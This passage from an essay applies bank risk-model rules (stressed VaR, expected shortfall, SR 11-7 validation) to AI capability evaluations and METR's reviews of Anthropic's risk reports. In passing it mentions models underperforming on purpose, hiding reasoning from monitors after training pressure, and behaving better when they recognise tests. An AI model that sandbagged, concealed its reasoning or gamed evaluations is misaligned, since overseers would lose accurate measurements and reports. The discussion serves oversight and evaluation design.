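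The committee also expected stressed VaR to make capital requirements less procyclical. If a crisis returns and ordinary VaR rises to the stressed level, this bank's requirement rises from $77.2 million to $110.3 million, a 43% increase. Under the old formula, it would have risen from $22.1 million to $55.2 million, a 150% increase. The bank needs the same extra $33.1 million either way, so the benefit comes from starting the crisis with more capital.

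Banks do not backtest stressed VaR. They count exceptions against ordinary VaR only, but those exceptions raise the multipliers on both measures. Under the US version of the rule, seven exceptions raise both multipliers to 3.65, which adds $16.7 million to this bank's capital requirement, including $12 million for the stressed part.

Counting exceptions against stressed VaR would not help much. If losses follow a normal distribution, the chance of a loss above the stressed VaR of $5.82 million on an ordinary day is about three in a billion. A stressed VaR half as large would still have no exceptions in about 63% of ordinary years, and only another crisis could show that it was too low.

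### From VaR to expected shortfall

Stressed VaR still does not measure how large the worst losses are. The later Basel rules replace both kinds of VaR in the capital formula with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

Suppose two banks each simulate 200 equally likely days. The five largest losses at the first bank are $2.0, $2.1, $2.2, $2.4 and $2.8 million. The second bank has the same losses except that the largest is $40 million. Both have a 99% VaR of $2.2 million, because two losses in 200 exceed that amount. The 97.5% expected shortfall, which is the average of the five largest losses, is $2.3 million at the first bank and $9.7 million at the second.

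The change makes almost no difference for a normal distribution, where expected shortfall at 97.5% is 2.34 standard deviations and VaR at 99% is 2.33. For a fat-tailed distribution (Student's t with four degrees of freedom), expected shortfall is about 7% higher than VaR.

The Basel Committee requires banks to calibrate expected shortfall to the 12 months in which their current portfolio would have lost the most. The search for that period must go back at least to 2007. Many of today's risk factors have no price history that long, so a bank can estimate the stressed figure from the factors that do. Suppose those factors give an expected shortfall of $20 million in the stressed year. On current data, they give $7.5 million and the full set gives $9 million. The bank multiplies $20 million by 9/7.5 and gets $24 million. It may do this only if the smaller set gives at least 75% of the full set's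 expected shortfall on current data, and here it gives 83%.

### Why the backtest still uses VaR

The capital requirement is now based on stressed expected shortfall, but banks still count exceptions against a one-day 99% VaR calculated from current data. This choice relates to a long debate about whether anyone can backtest expected shortfall.

Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, proved that expected shortfall, unlike VaR, is not elicitable on its own. A measure is elicitable if some scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score only when they state its true value, as Brier's rule does for probabilities.

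To see why, suppose a forecaster must state the average loss in the worst half of outcomes. Market A always loses $2 million. Market B loses $4 million a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. The right answer is $2 million for each market. A scoring rule that rewarded the right answer would give $2 million the best expected score in both markets, and therefore also when a coin toss decides which market applies. But with the coin toss, the worst half of outcomes averages a loss of $2.5 million, so the rule would reward a wrong answer.

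Acerbi and Szekely (2014) argued in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* that expected shortfall can be backtested, contrary to what some people had concluded, because elicitability matters for ranking rival forecasters, not for testing one of them. The regulators' test of VaR, for example, only counts exceptions and never uses VaR's scoring rule. One of the tests Acerbi and Szekely proposed adds up the losses on days when the loss exceeds the 97.5% VaR and compares the total with what the risk model implies. In 250 days there should be 6.25 such days, so if expected shortfall is $2.34 million, the losses should total about $14.6 million. An actual total of $26 million is 1.78 times that. Acerbi and Szekely found that an accurate risk model would exceed a ratio of about 1.7 only 5% of the time under a wide range of distributions, so the supervisor would reject this model. Fissler and Ziegel (2016)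 later showed that VaR and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair.

I think Acerbi and Szekely were right that elicitability is no obstacle to a backtest.

Counting VaR exceptions has a practical advantage, because one enormous loss can dominate a total but adds only one to a count. For AI, a registrar who wants a worst-case forecast could avoid the dispute by asking for a percentile, such as the score that a later test result has a 90% chance of falling below.

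### Risk factors with too little data

Some prices appear too rarely to support either measure. Under the UK version of the rules, a risk factor is modellable if, over the past 12 months, the bank can show either at least 24 verifiable prices, with at least four in every 90-day period, or at least 100 verifiable prices. The data must also meet quality standards. A bond that traded 30 times between January and April and then not at all would fail.

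The bank has to take such a factor out of its expected shortfall calculation and hold capital for the loss in a separate stress scenario, which must be at least as prudent as that calculation. If the bank can't produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it has to use the maximum possible loss, which is $10 million for a $10 million holding of the bond.

This charge can also be grounds for disregarding an exception. Suppose a non-modellable factor causes a trading desk to lose $1.5 million on a day when its VaR was $1 million. The Basel Committee lets the bank disregard the exception only if the charge for that factor exceeds the whole loss and the supervisor doesn't object. A charge of $0.8 million would cover the $0.5 million excess over VaR, but the exception would still count.

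The Bank of England's *CP9/26* (2026), a consultation by the PRA, reports that the charge makes up a material portion of capital under the new approach and applies to many more factors than expected. The PRA proposes to separate factors that only have too few prices from those whose data is also poor. The first kind would stay in the expected shortfall calculation and carry an extra charge, while the second would remain outside it. The extra charges would also add up to a smaller total. Four charges of $1 million would come to $2 million if the factors are uncorrelated, compared with about $2.9 million under the standard Basel formula for factors that affect more than one company.

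### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Most large banks do not yet set capital with expected shortfall. US banks still use VaR and stressed VaR. On 19 March 2026 the US agencies proposed an expected shortfall measure, which the Federal Reserve (2026) said would better account for extreme losses. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, reported that the proposal had no deadline. It was still a proposal in July, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026).

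The EU has postponed its version twice, and the rules are now due to apply from 1 January 2027. In June the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* announced a multiplier that would offset increases in capital for three years, unless Parliament or the Council objected. The details were still moving on 3 December, when Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, reported on changes to the final package. (FRTB, the fundamental review of the trading book, is the industry's name for these rules.)

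Britain will apply most of the new rules in January 2027 and those for banks' own risk models in January 2028. The PRA also proposes that failing the attribution test have no automatic consequence for the first three years. Banks had questioned whether the test can distinguish good risk models from poor ones, and the PRA wants more data before it settles the pass marks. An attribution test for AI evaluations could sensibly begin with a similar trial period.

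Even where the rules apply, banks can avoid most of these requirements by using the regulators' standard formula. BMO and UBS have both done so, according to *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026). The PRA found that a "surprisingly small number" of British firms planned to use their own risk models. Risk managers expect the reforms to change this only slightly, according to *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026). An AI developer that found stress testing too expensive could likewise accept stronger safeguards by default, which would be reasonable if those safeguards were strict enough.

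### A stressed evaluation

An AI model's abilities can change after release even if its weights do not, because people find better ways to use it. A stressed evaluation would change the conditions but keep the AI model fixed, as stressed VaR keeps the portfolio fixed. The figures here are invented and continue the earlier example, in which an AI model reaches the threshold if it can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks.

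| Condition | Ordinary evaluation | Stressed evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Expert work on elicitation | 40 hours | 400 hours |
| Computing per attempt | 1 million tokens (the pieces of text an AI model reads and writes) | 50 million tokens |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 20, with word of whether each one worked |
| Tools | Those sold with the product | Custom software for the tasks |
| Further training | None | On similar tasks |
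| Safeguards | On | Removed |
| **Tasks solved** | **34** | **63** |

The developer should publish both results. The ordinary one describes what most customers could do, and the stressed one describes what a well-funded group could do if it stole the weights. Adding the two scores, as Basel 2.5 adds two capital charges, would make no sense. If the threat comes from well-funded attackers, the developer should judge the threshold by the stressed result. Here the AI model is above the threshold, although its ordinary score of 34 is well below the limit of 50 that the developer used earlier.

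Some developers already promise part of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to use further training and better tools, and to extrapolate its elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers it has in mind. The reviewers scored this commitment at 75% and noted that the developer could describe those resources in more detail.

Banks also have to consider how long they would need to exit a position. The Basel rules assume ten days for shares in large companies and up to 120 for some complex credit risks. The AI counterpart is the time a developer would need to withdraw a model or strengthen its safeguards. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, this may take days. A developer cannot recall published weights, so the stressed evaluation should allow for years of improvement. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) tested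 two families of open-weight models and found that removing safeguards had a larger effect on a proxy for dangerous ability in larger models.

### How much scores rise with effort

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured two of these conditions, computing and repeated attempts. They ran six AI models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with far more tokens than usual and up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the runs, the AI model learned after each answer whether it was right. The table shows average gains in percentage points. The column for a tenfold increase is calculated from the others, assuming that each tenfold increase adds the same amount.

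| Benchmark | Usual limit | Raised to | Gain from more tokens | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1m | 10m | 11.7 | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5m | 11.9 | 6.3 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3m | 10m | 1.3 | 9.2 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16m | 30m | 0.3 | 1.0 | 14.4 |
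| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10m | 0.3 | 0.1 | 14.2 |

The gains from more tokens and from repeated answers can't be added together, because repeated answers also use tokens. TerminalBench scores rose only a little with more tokens, when the limit was raised by about a third. A tenfold increase would give a gain close to FrontierMath's. HealthBench scores barely rose with a limit 625 times as high, but they rose a good deal with repeated answers. Evaluators therefore have to find the conditions that matter for each ability, much as a bank has to find the year that would hurt its own portfolio.

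Some of these gains would be hard to achieve in practice. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the AI model's answers was right, even when the model had no way to identify the right one. This method is fair for hacking, because a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. But someone following instructions for a biological weapon may not find out for weeks whether they work, and each wrong answer could waste materials and time. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between AI models.

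The reported gains are probably too low in other respects. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, with no further training and no task-specific tools. They also found that more computing still improved results at the highest limits in two sets of hacking tests. On 71 short hacking challenges, all ten AI models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Evaluators could use McFadyen and colleagues' measure of this improvement to decide when to stop raising the token limit. The measure is the gain from the last doubling of the limit divided by 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of two), which gives the gain per tenfold increase. If an AI model solves 58% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 60% with 50 million, the rate is 6.6 points. McFadyen and colleagues call anything below one point weak growth. A developer who ends a stressed evaluation at 6.6 points has measured what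 the AI model can do at that level of spending but hasn't found its maximum performance.

### Replaying a crisis that has not happened

The main weakness of the comparison is that a bank can look up what happened to prices in 2008, but an AI evaluator has no record of the tools that people will build next year. An evaluator can test with 50 million tokens because someone can buy them today, but can't test with a technique that nobody has thought of yet.

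However, banks also have to look beyond the historical record for their rarest losses, and they have no better way to do this than AI evaluators do. They must set capital for defaults in the trading book at a 99.9% level over one year, and the Basel Committee concedes that standard backtesting can't validate a risk model at that level. It instead requires stress tests and other indirect checks, which must go beyond "the range of events experienced historically".

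Evaluators have one advantage in that they can retest an old AI model, whose weights have not changed, with newer methods. The difference between the old and new scores is a measured elicitation gap. McFadyen and colleagues showed that such retests are practical by running AI models from 2025 and 2026 under the same conditions. Developers would need to keep frozen copies of their models and the original test settings.

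Suppose a developer has retested six older AI models a year after their original evaluations, and they solved 4, 6, 9, 11, 15 and 27 more of the 100 hacking tasks than they did the first time. A new model solves 45. Adding the average gain of 12 gives 57, just below the threshold of 60. Adding the largest gain, which is closer to the Basel practice of using the worst year on record, gives 72, which is above the threshold.

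Even the largest past gap may be too small for the next AI model. If the new model's gap is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of seven, it has a one in seven chance of exceeding the other six. The developer would need 19 older models to reduce that chance to 5%. The true chance is probably higher than one in seven, because newer models generally make better use of large token limits, as McFadyen and colleagues found. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than most of the later ones.

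Adding points also fails when the gap is very large. GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to 71% in the software test described earlier, and adding 66 points to a score of 45% gives an impossible 111%. Multiplying the odds of success instead keeps the result below 100%. GPT-4 Turbo's odds rose from 5:95 to 71:29, or about 47 times, and multiplying the odds at 45% by 47 gives a score of about 97%. One extreme case shouldn't set the allowance for every AI model, but it shows that a moderate score doesn't rule out a much higher capability.

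Retests also make a stressed AI forecast easier to check than stressed VaR. A bank may wait decades for a crisis as bad as 2008, whereas better ways of using AI models appear every year. A developer could register a 90% forecast that a named evaluator, using the best methods available in 12 months' time and a stated budget, will solve fewer than 60 tasks with the frozen copy. The result would arrive on schedule and count as a hit or a miss. (An AI model that underperforms on purpose could spoil both tests.)

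### Threats that have no evaluation

If nobody has a test for some threat, the developer has no evaluation to stress and no score to report, and readers may take its silence as reassurance. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to identify the risks that their risk models miss or capture badly, and to hold capital for them. A developer could publish a similar list of threats it has considered but cannot test for. Outside reviewers would need to add to the list, since a company has little reason to look hard for threats that would delay its own release.

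The strictest charge would follow the Basel rule on maximum possible loss and treat every untested threat as if the AI model were above the threshold. Applied to every threat that anyone could imagine, this would stop all releases, including those of harmless AI models. The PRA's proposed split suggests something more workable:

- Where a sound test exists but has few realistic results behind it, the developer would use the score with a wider safety margin.
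- Where no sound test exists, experts would write a scenario for how the AI model could contribute to severe harm, and the developer would apply safeguards sufficient for that scenario.
- Where the developer can't produce a scenario that an independent reviewer accepts, it would treat the AI model as above the threshold for that threat.

Precautions for several untested threats need not add up the way capital charges do. Releasing an AI model first to a small group of vetted users limits the harm from many threats at once, so four untested threats would not require four separate delays. However, this does not protect against theft of the weights or against what the model might do inside the company, so those threats would need their own safeguards.

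The Basel rule for excusing exceptions would also be useful here. If an untested threat later proved real, the registrar could leave it out of the developer's count of misses, provided the developer had listed the threat beforehand and had safeguards strong enough to contain the whole harm. Developers would then have a reason to list more threats. They would also have a reason to pay for new tests, because a good test could replace an unnecessary precaution.

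## Independent validation under SR 11-7 and its 2026 replacement

An AI developer that writes its own tests, chooses its own stressed conditions and lists its own untested threats has many chances to be too lenient with itself. Banks have the same problem, because the people who build a risk model know it best and usually want the bank to use it. In April 2011 two American supervisors issued guidance to banks on having someone else check the model.

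The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7 after the Federal Reserve letter that accompanied it, covers every method that turns data and assumptions into numerical estimates. That includes methods for approving loans and pricing rarely traded bonds as well as risk models. Many of these methods cannot be checked against a daily profit or loss, so they resemble AI evaluations more than VaR does. Purely qualitative judgements, as many AI threshold judgements are, fall outside the definition, but the agencies say in a footnote that banks should apply a rigorous control process to those too.

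### Three kinds of check

The agencies divided validation into three parts. The examples here use the bank with $100 million of shares.

| Part | What the reviewers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Examine the design, assumptions and data, and change the inputs to see how far the result moves | Data from a calm year gives a VaR of $2.33 million, and data from a bad year gives $5.82 million |
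| Ongoing monitoring | Check that the data and computer code are right, and compare the results with another method's | A second method gives $2.9 million, so the bank has to explain the difference |
| Outcomes analysis | Compare forecasts with what happened, which includes backtesting | The bank has seven exceptions in a year, when two or three would be normal |

Reviewers can examine a method's design before the method has made any forecasts, whereas a VaR backtest needs about a year of results. Under SR 11-7, a bank validates a method before first using it and again after any material change, and reviews it at least once a year. If reviewers find significant faults, the bank should stop using the method, or use it only under very tight limits, until it fixes them.

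For forecasts that take years to resolve, the agencies wanted banks to add early-warning measures that start soon after the method comes into use, while still collecting data for the full backtest. They also warned that good results on data held back during development do not replace a backtest. The same limit applies to an AI developer's secret test tasks, which can show whether a model has merely memorised the public tasks but not whether performance on either set predicts harm.

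### Effective challenge

All three checks depend on the people who carry them out. The agencies' guiding principle was effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a method's weaknesses and get them fixed. It has three conditions:

- **Incentives.** The reviewers should gain nothing from approving the method. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the trading desk's profits would fail this condition.
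- **Competence.** They need the technical skill to take the method apart and enough knowledge of the business to see how the bank uses it.
- **Influence.** Someone has to act on what they find. This requires formal authority, standing within the bank and support from senior managers.

A review that fails any one of these can be worthless. Suppose a skilled and disinterested reviewer finds that the bank's standard deviation should be 1.24% instead of 1%. If the head of trading can ignore the finding, the bank still holds $5.3 million too little capital.

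The agencies did not want to rely on complaints from a method's users, because users are less likely to question a result that favours them. A trading desk will protest if VaR is so high that it limits trading, but has little reason to mention that VaR looks low. If a method makes ten errors that overstate risk and ten that understate it, and staff find eight of the first kind but only two of the second, then eight of the ten remaining errors make the bank look safer than it is. Staff at an AI developer may likewise search hard for a bug when a test puts their AI model above a threshold, and accept the result when it doesn't.

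The agencies judged independence by "actions and outcomes", so reviewers need not sit in a separate department. One sign of influence they looked for was a pattern of cases in which a review had changed a method or its use. Internal auditors check whether the validation happened on time, whether the reviewers had the right incentives and whether the bank kept to the limits the reviewers set, but they do not repeat the validation. An auditor who has done some of the validation may not assess the overall system.

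### When a method is hard to validate

Four provisions of SR 11-7 deal with problems that AI developers have in a more severe form.

If a bank has too little data to validate a method, it must document this, tell senior managers and make up for the uncertainty with **compensating controls**. For instance, it might let a desk trade a new product only in small amounts. Applied to AI, this rule would make extra safeguards the default for powerful models, because almost every judgement about capability thresholds lacks the data for a proper backtest.

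Banks also have to track **overrides**, cases where staff ignore, alter or reverse a method's result. Each override shows that the method has a limitation, or that staff think it does. If overrides are frequent, or if they consistently improve the forecasts, the method probably needs rebuilding.

When a bank adjusts a method, it should run the old and new versions in parallel and test both against the same outcomes. If the new version does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the old one. Without this comparison, a bank could change methods after every bad year and never build up a record on any of them.

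Finally, a bank that calls its estimates conservative has to define what that means and measure it. Suppose the bank with the faulty risk model reports its 99.5% loss, $2.58 million, and calls this conservative because the rules require only 99%. Its model understates the standard deviation, which is really $1.24 million. The reported figure therefore covers only 98.1% of days, and 99% coverage would take $2.88 million. The agencies also worried that a bank might use conservatism as an excuse for not improving its method. A developer that treats every AI model as above the threshold, as a precaution, has a similar excuse for never building a better test.

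### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) drops much of the detail but keeps the three kinds of check and effective challenge. It rewords the conditions for effective challenge as expertise, independence, and standing and influence.

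| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the agencies supervise, scaled to size and complexity | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets, and smaller ones with unusual exposure |
| Methods | Any quantitative method that produces estimates | Only complex ones; simple spreadsheet arithmetic, generative AI and agentic AI are outside its scope |
| Frequency | Review at least once a year | Depends on the method's purpose, changes and data |
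| Use before validation | Allowed if data are too scarce, with compensating controls | Allowed in certain circumstances, such as an urgent business need, with appropriate controls |
| Overrides, parallel testing, measured conservatism | A separate provision for each | No provision |
| Non-compliance | No statement | No supervisory criticism |

The new text therefore omits three of the four provisions most useful for AI and loosens the fourth. Banks can still follow the original provisions. Supervisors can no longer criticise a bank simply for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of these methods leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

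The agencies said they had drawn on fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and wanted banks to focus on the greatest risks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, notes that the OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that the old guidance did not require yearly validation. Presumably some banks or examiners had thought it did. There is a reasonable case for the change, because a bank can complete an annual checklist without anyone challenging its models, and experts who spend a month revalidating a minor method have less time for the trading book.

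The case against it is that validators most need outside backing when their findings are unwelcome. A validator could once warn the head of trading that the supervisor would object, but that warning now carries less weight. Under SR 26-2, influence is still a condition of effective challenge, but validators have lost one source of it.

Neither side has much evidence. The agencies gave no figures on how often validation under SR 11-7 had caught a fault or prevented a loss. Successes are hard to count because a bank that rejects a bad method never suffers the losses it would have caused. Failures are easier to see. In 2012, a year after the guidance appeared, JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades whose risk it had measured with a method its own reviewers had approved.

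The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, from the 2026 guidance because both are new and changing quickly. A bank that lets an AI agent handle payments must therefore choose its own controls. In April the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of such systems "in the near future". Neither the 2011 nor the 2026 document applies to AI developers, who would have to adopt the procedure voluntarily or under some other law. Developers would do better to start from the 2011 version because its extra detail covers cases where data are scarce.

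### Validating a threshold judgement

Suppose a developer has declared an AI model below a hacking threshold because the model solved 45 of 100 tasks. As before, the threshold is 60 and the developer requires a score below 50. The developer asks an independent team to validate the judgement before release. (All the results are invented.)

1. **Define the use.** The developer built the test to decide whether to sell access to the AI model. If it now wants to publish the weights, it is putting the test to a new use, which needs a new validation, because outsiders could retrain the model and remove its safeguards.

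2. **Examine the design.** The reviewers ask hacking experts whether an attacker could succeed without the skills in the test. They also change the settings. Doubling the token limit raises the score to 49, and allowing three attempts raises it to 51. Both changes together raise it to 58, more than the two separate gains would suggest. The judgement therefore depends on how many attempts the developer allowed.

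3. **Check the process.** The reviewers read 20 of the 55 failed attempts, chosen at random, and find that four failed because a tool crashed. At that rate, about 11 of the 55 failures tell us nothing about the AI model's ability, and the score could be as high as 56. The developer has to repair the tool and rerun all 55.

4. **Compare with another method.** An outside evaluator uses its own tasks and estimates that the AI model would solve 52 of the developer's. The reviewers look for the cause of the difference. Had the two results agreed, this would be only mild reassurance, since both teams might have used the same weak elicitation.

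5. **Count the overrides.** In the developer's last 20 judgements, the score was at or above the limit eight times, and managers declared the AI model below the threshold anyway in six of those cases. If later outcomes support the managers in five of the six, the developer should redesign the test. If outcomes support them in only two, the test was giving useful warnings and the managers were dismissing them.

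6. **Compare outcomes.** The developer registers a forecast of a later, stronger test, and a registrar counts the misses. If the developer introduces a new evaluation, it uses both versions to forecast the same results until one has clearly done better.

7. **Add controls for whatever remains unknown.** The later test may take a year. Until then, the developer releases the AI model only to vetted users, or applies the safeguards it would use above the threshold.

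A developer that calls its ten-task margin conservative would also have to publish how often later tests found more than ten additional tasks. This use of "conservative" is better than the usual one because the published results could show that the developer was wrong.

The first four steps need no record of past judgements, so a developer could begin with its next AI model. In their first year, these steps would probably reveal more faults than counting misses would. They could not establish that an evaluation that looks sound predicts what people will do with the AI model. The sixth step is meant to establish that.

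### What METR could see

The closest existing arrangement is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The reviewers were competent to assess them, but for most of the series they saw only part of the evidence.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the full report and a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. The report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken its performance on relevant abilities. METR wanted to compare the answers with what employees said independently, but had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much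 effective computing power had gone into the models.

One of METR's questions exposed an error. Anthropic had answered that its training put negligible pressure on the AI model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. Such pressure matters because a model rewarded in training for innocent-looking reasoning may stop writing down what a monitor needs to see. METR's request for details is much like a bank validator asking where a number came from.

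The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers asked more than two dozen questions and agreed that the sabotage risk was very low but not negligible. They were less convinced by the evidence, because the model might recognise tests and behave better in them, and because little in the report set an upper limit on what the model could do unaided.

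Anthropic's main evidence for such a limit was a survey of 16 staff. It reported that none of them thought the AI model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out that five had at first answered differently, with three calling this likely and two already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. A bank would have to log these changes as overrides, affecting nearly a third of the answers and all in the direction that suited the company. The five may simply have misunderstood the question, but METR could not tell because it had no detailed account of the follow-up.

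Independent evaluators' access improved a great deal in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving access like an employee's, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. The change came too late for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's internal report. Two reviews that METR published on 5 November benefited from the new access.

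The new access mattered because Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference matters because a doubling plausibly caused by automation would cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

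METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the AI models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's companion study, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. With a range that wide, the chance that the pace has doubled is close to even. A stated probability would have made this clear to readers, but "not yet" did not. Describing the estimate as more likely too high is also a claim of conservatism, which SR 11-7 would require the company to measure.

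The public still cannot check most of this. The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers speed up, which is a serious concern if faster progress is itself the danger. Banks also keep their validation reports confidential, but their supervisors can read them. Without a supervisor who can read the redacted evidence, the public has to trust METR.

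### What the reviews changed

METR's reviews have changed Anthropic's reports. An earlier draft of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version listed nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new. In March 2026, after Anthropic revised its report, METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones and one that private correspondence had already settled. But METR still considered the February report's conclusion on automated research inadequately supported, even after taking Anthropic's planned changes into account.

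These were all changes to arguments and evidence. None of the reviews describes Anthropic delaying, restricting or withdrawing an AI model because of what METR found. The timing made this unlikely, since Opus 4.6 had been on public sale for weeks when METR finished the March review. METR counted the lack of major incidents during those weeks as evidence, and said it would otherwise have been less confident. A bank's validators have to reach their view before the method goes into use, without that kind of evidence.

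METR seems to have had little effect on the point most relevant to backtesting. In 2025 it recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its AI models' performance. Five months later it still found a relative lack of falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete.

Critics without a formal role have less influence still, even when they know the subject well. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's judgement about chemical and biological weapons. It estimates that the human participants in one test of RNA sequence design had two to ten times the AI model's resources. If so, the comparison may have understated the model's ability. It also found that Anthropic had developed no new automated tests for one of its chemical and biological thresholds since at least late May. Anthropic can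 ignore these objections because they were made in a forum post, whereas a bank would have to record and answer them if its validators raised them.

METR already grades its objections, so a developer could attach a consequence to each grade. A critical issue, which METR defines as one likely to affect the report's main conclusion, would prevent the developer from relying on the judgement. A significant issue would require compensating controls until the developer had resolved it, and the developer would record a minor one. This would give reviewers influence without letting them run the company. It would also give developers a reason to press for milder grades, so it matters who appoints the reviewers and what happens to reviewers who refuse to soften theirs.

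### Who chooses the reviewers

Anthropic's policy has sensible rules on conflicts of interest. Reviewing organisations, individual reviewers and their managers may not have a financial interest in the company. The individual reviewers and their managers also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but needs the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members may not directly own its shares.

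A reviewer that owns no shares in the company it reviews can still fear losing access. Until recently, Anthropic could also veto publication. It had that right over both the March review and the one by Jurkovic and colleagues, but did not use it. In March, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the AI model. For the November reviews, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing material. The November terms are much better because readers at least know when something is missing.

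The policy requires a full external review only if the report is significantly redacted and covers an AI model that Anthropic itself has concluded is above the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, it therefore doesn't have to get the review that might catch the mistake. The November findings show that this could matter in practice, although Anthropic had arranged a review anyway. The Trust can also request a review, but Zvi noted when the August report came out that the Trust had not done so. It would be safer to require a review whenever an AI model comes within some distance of a threshold, or whenever its developer can't say how far away it is.

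Even a compulsory review would start only after the chief executive and the safety officer had approved the Risk Report. They send the approved report to the board and the Trust, and the reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic intends to work towards having the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, but the review would still follow the executives' approval.

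The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as published in July 2025, goes further in one respect. Developers that sign it agree to have independent outside evaluators test AI models that pose systemic risks, whether or not the developer thinks a model has crossed a threshold. The Code makes exceptions for an AI model that is similarly safe to one already assessed, and for a developer that has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The first exception depends on the developer's own comparison of the two models, so it is partly circular in the same way as Anthropic's rule. The second is like a bank's lack of data, and under SR 11-7's approach a developer with no available evaluator would need additional controls.

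Outside reviewers also can't be present for every decision, so banks employ their own validators and auditors. Anthropic has some of the internal checks it would need. Its stress-testing team writes internal reviews, at least 200 employees can read the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude, the company's AI model, of the misalignment assessment. This review may well identify gaps in an argument, but it shouldn't count as independent because Claude belongs to the family of models being assessed.

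In the policy, Anthropic also promises regular internal reviews of how it carries the policy out, but doesn't specify who will conduct them or whom those people will report to. In a bank, internal auditors answer to the board. An internal auditor who answered to the board of an AI developer could check that the tests ran as described, that the log of overrides was complete, and that reviewers saw the evidence they asked for. These checks would not require the auditor to decide whether the AI model was dangerous, and they would leave METR and others more time for that question.

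## How tested firms can improve their results without improving their forecasts

A bank can avoid exceptions by forecasting its losses better, or by reporting a VaR so high that losses rarely exceed it. For years, many large banks had far fewer exceptions than accurate risk models would have produced.

### Too few exceptions

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) uses daily forecasts and results from six large US banks, mostly for January 1998 to March 2000. Accurate risk models would have produced about 36 exceptions over the banks' combined 3,640 trading days, but the banks had 16. At four of the six, the average VaR was at least 1.6 times the loss that the bank exceeded on 1% of days, and at one it was more than three times that loss.

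Fourteen of the 16 exceptions came between August and October 1998, when Russia's default disrupted markets. In the other months, the six banks had two exceptions in 3,255 days. VaR was therefore too high in ordinary conditions and too low during the crisis. One bank's loss during the crisis months exceeded its VaR by more than ten times its average VaR for the period.

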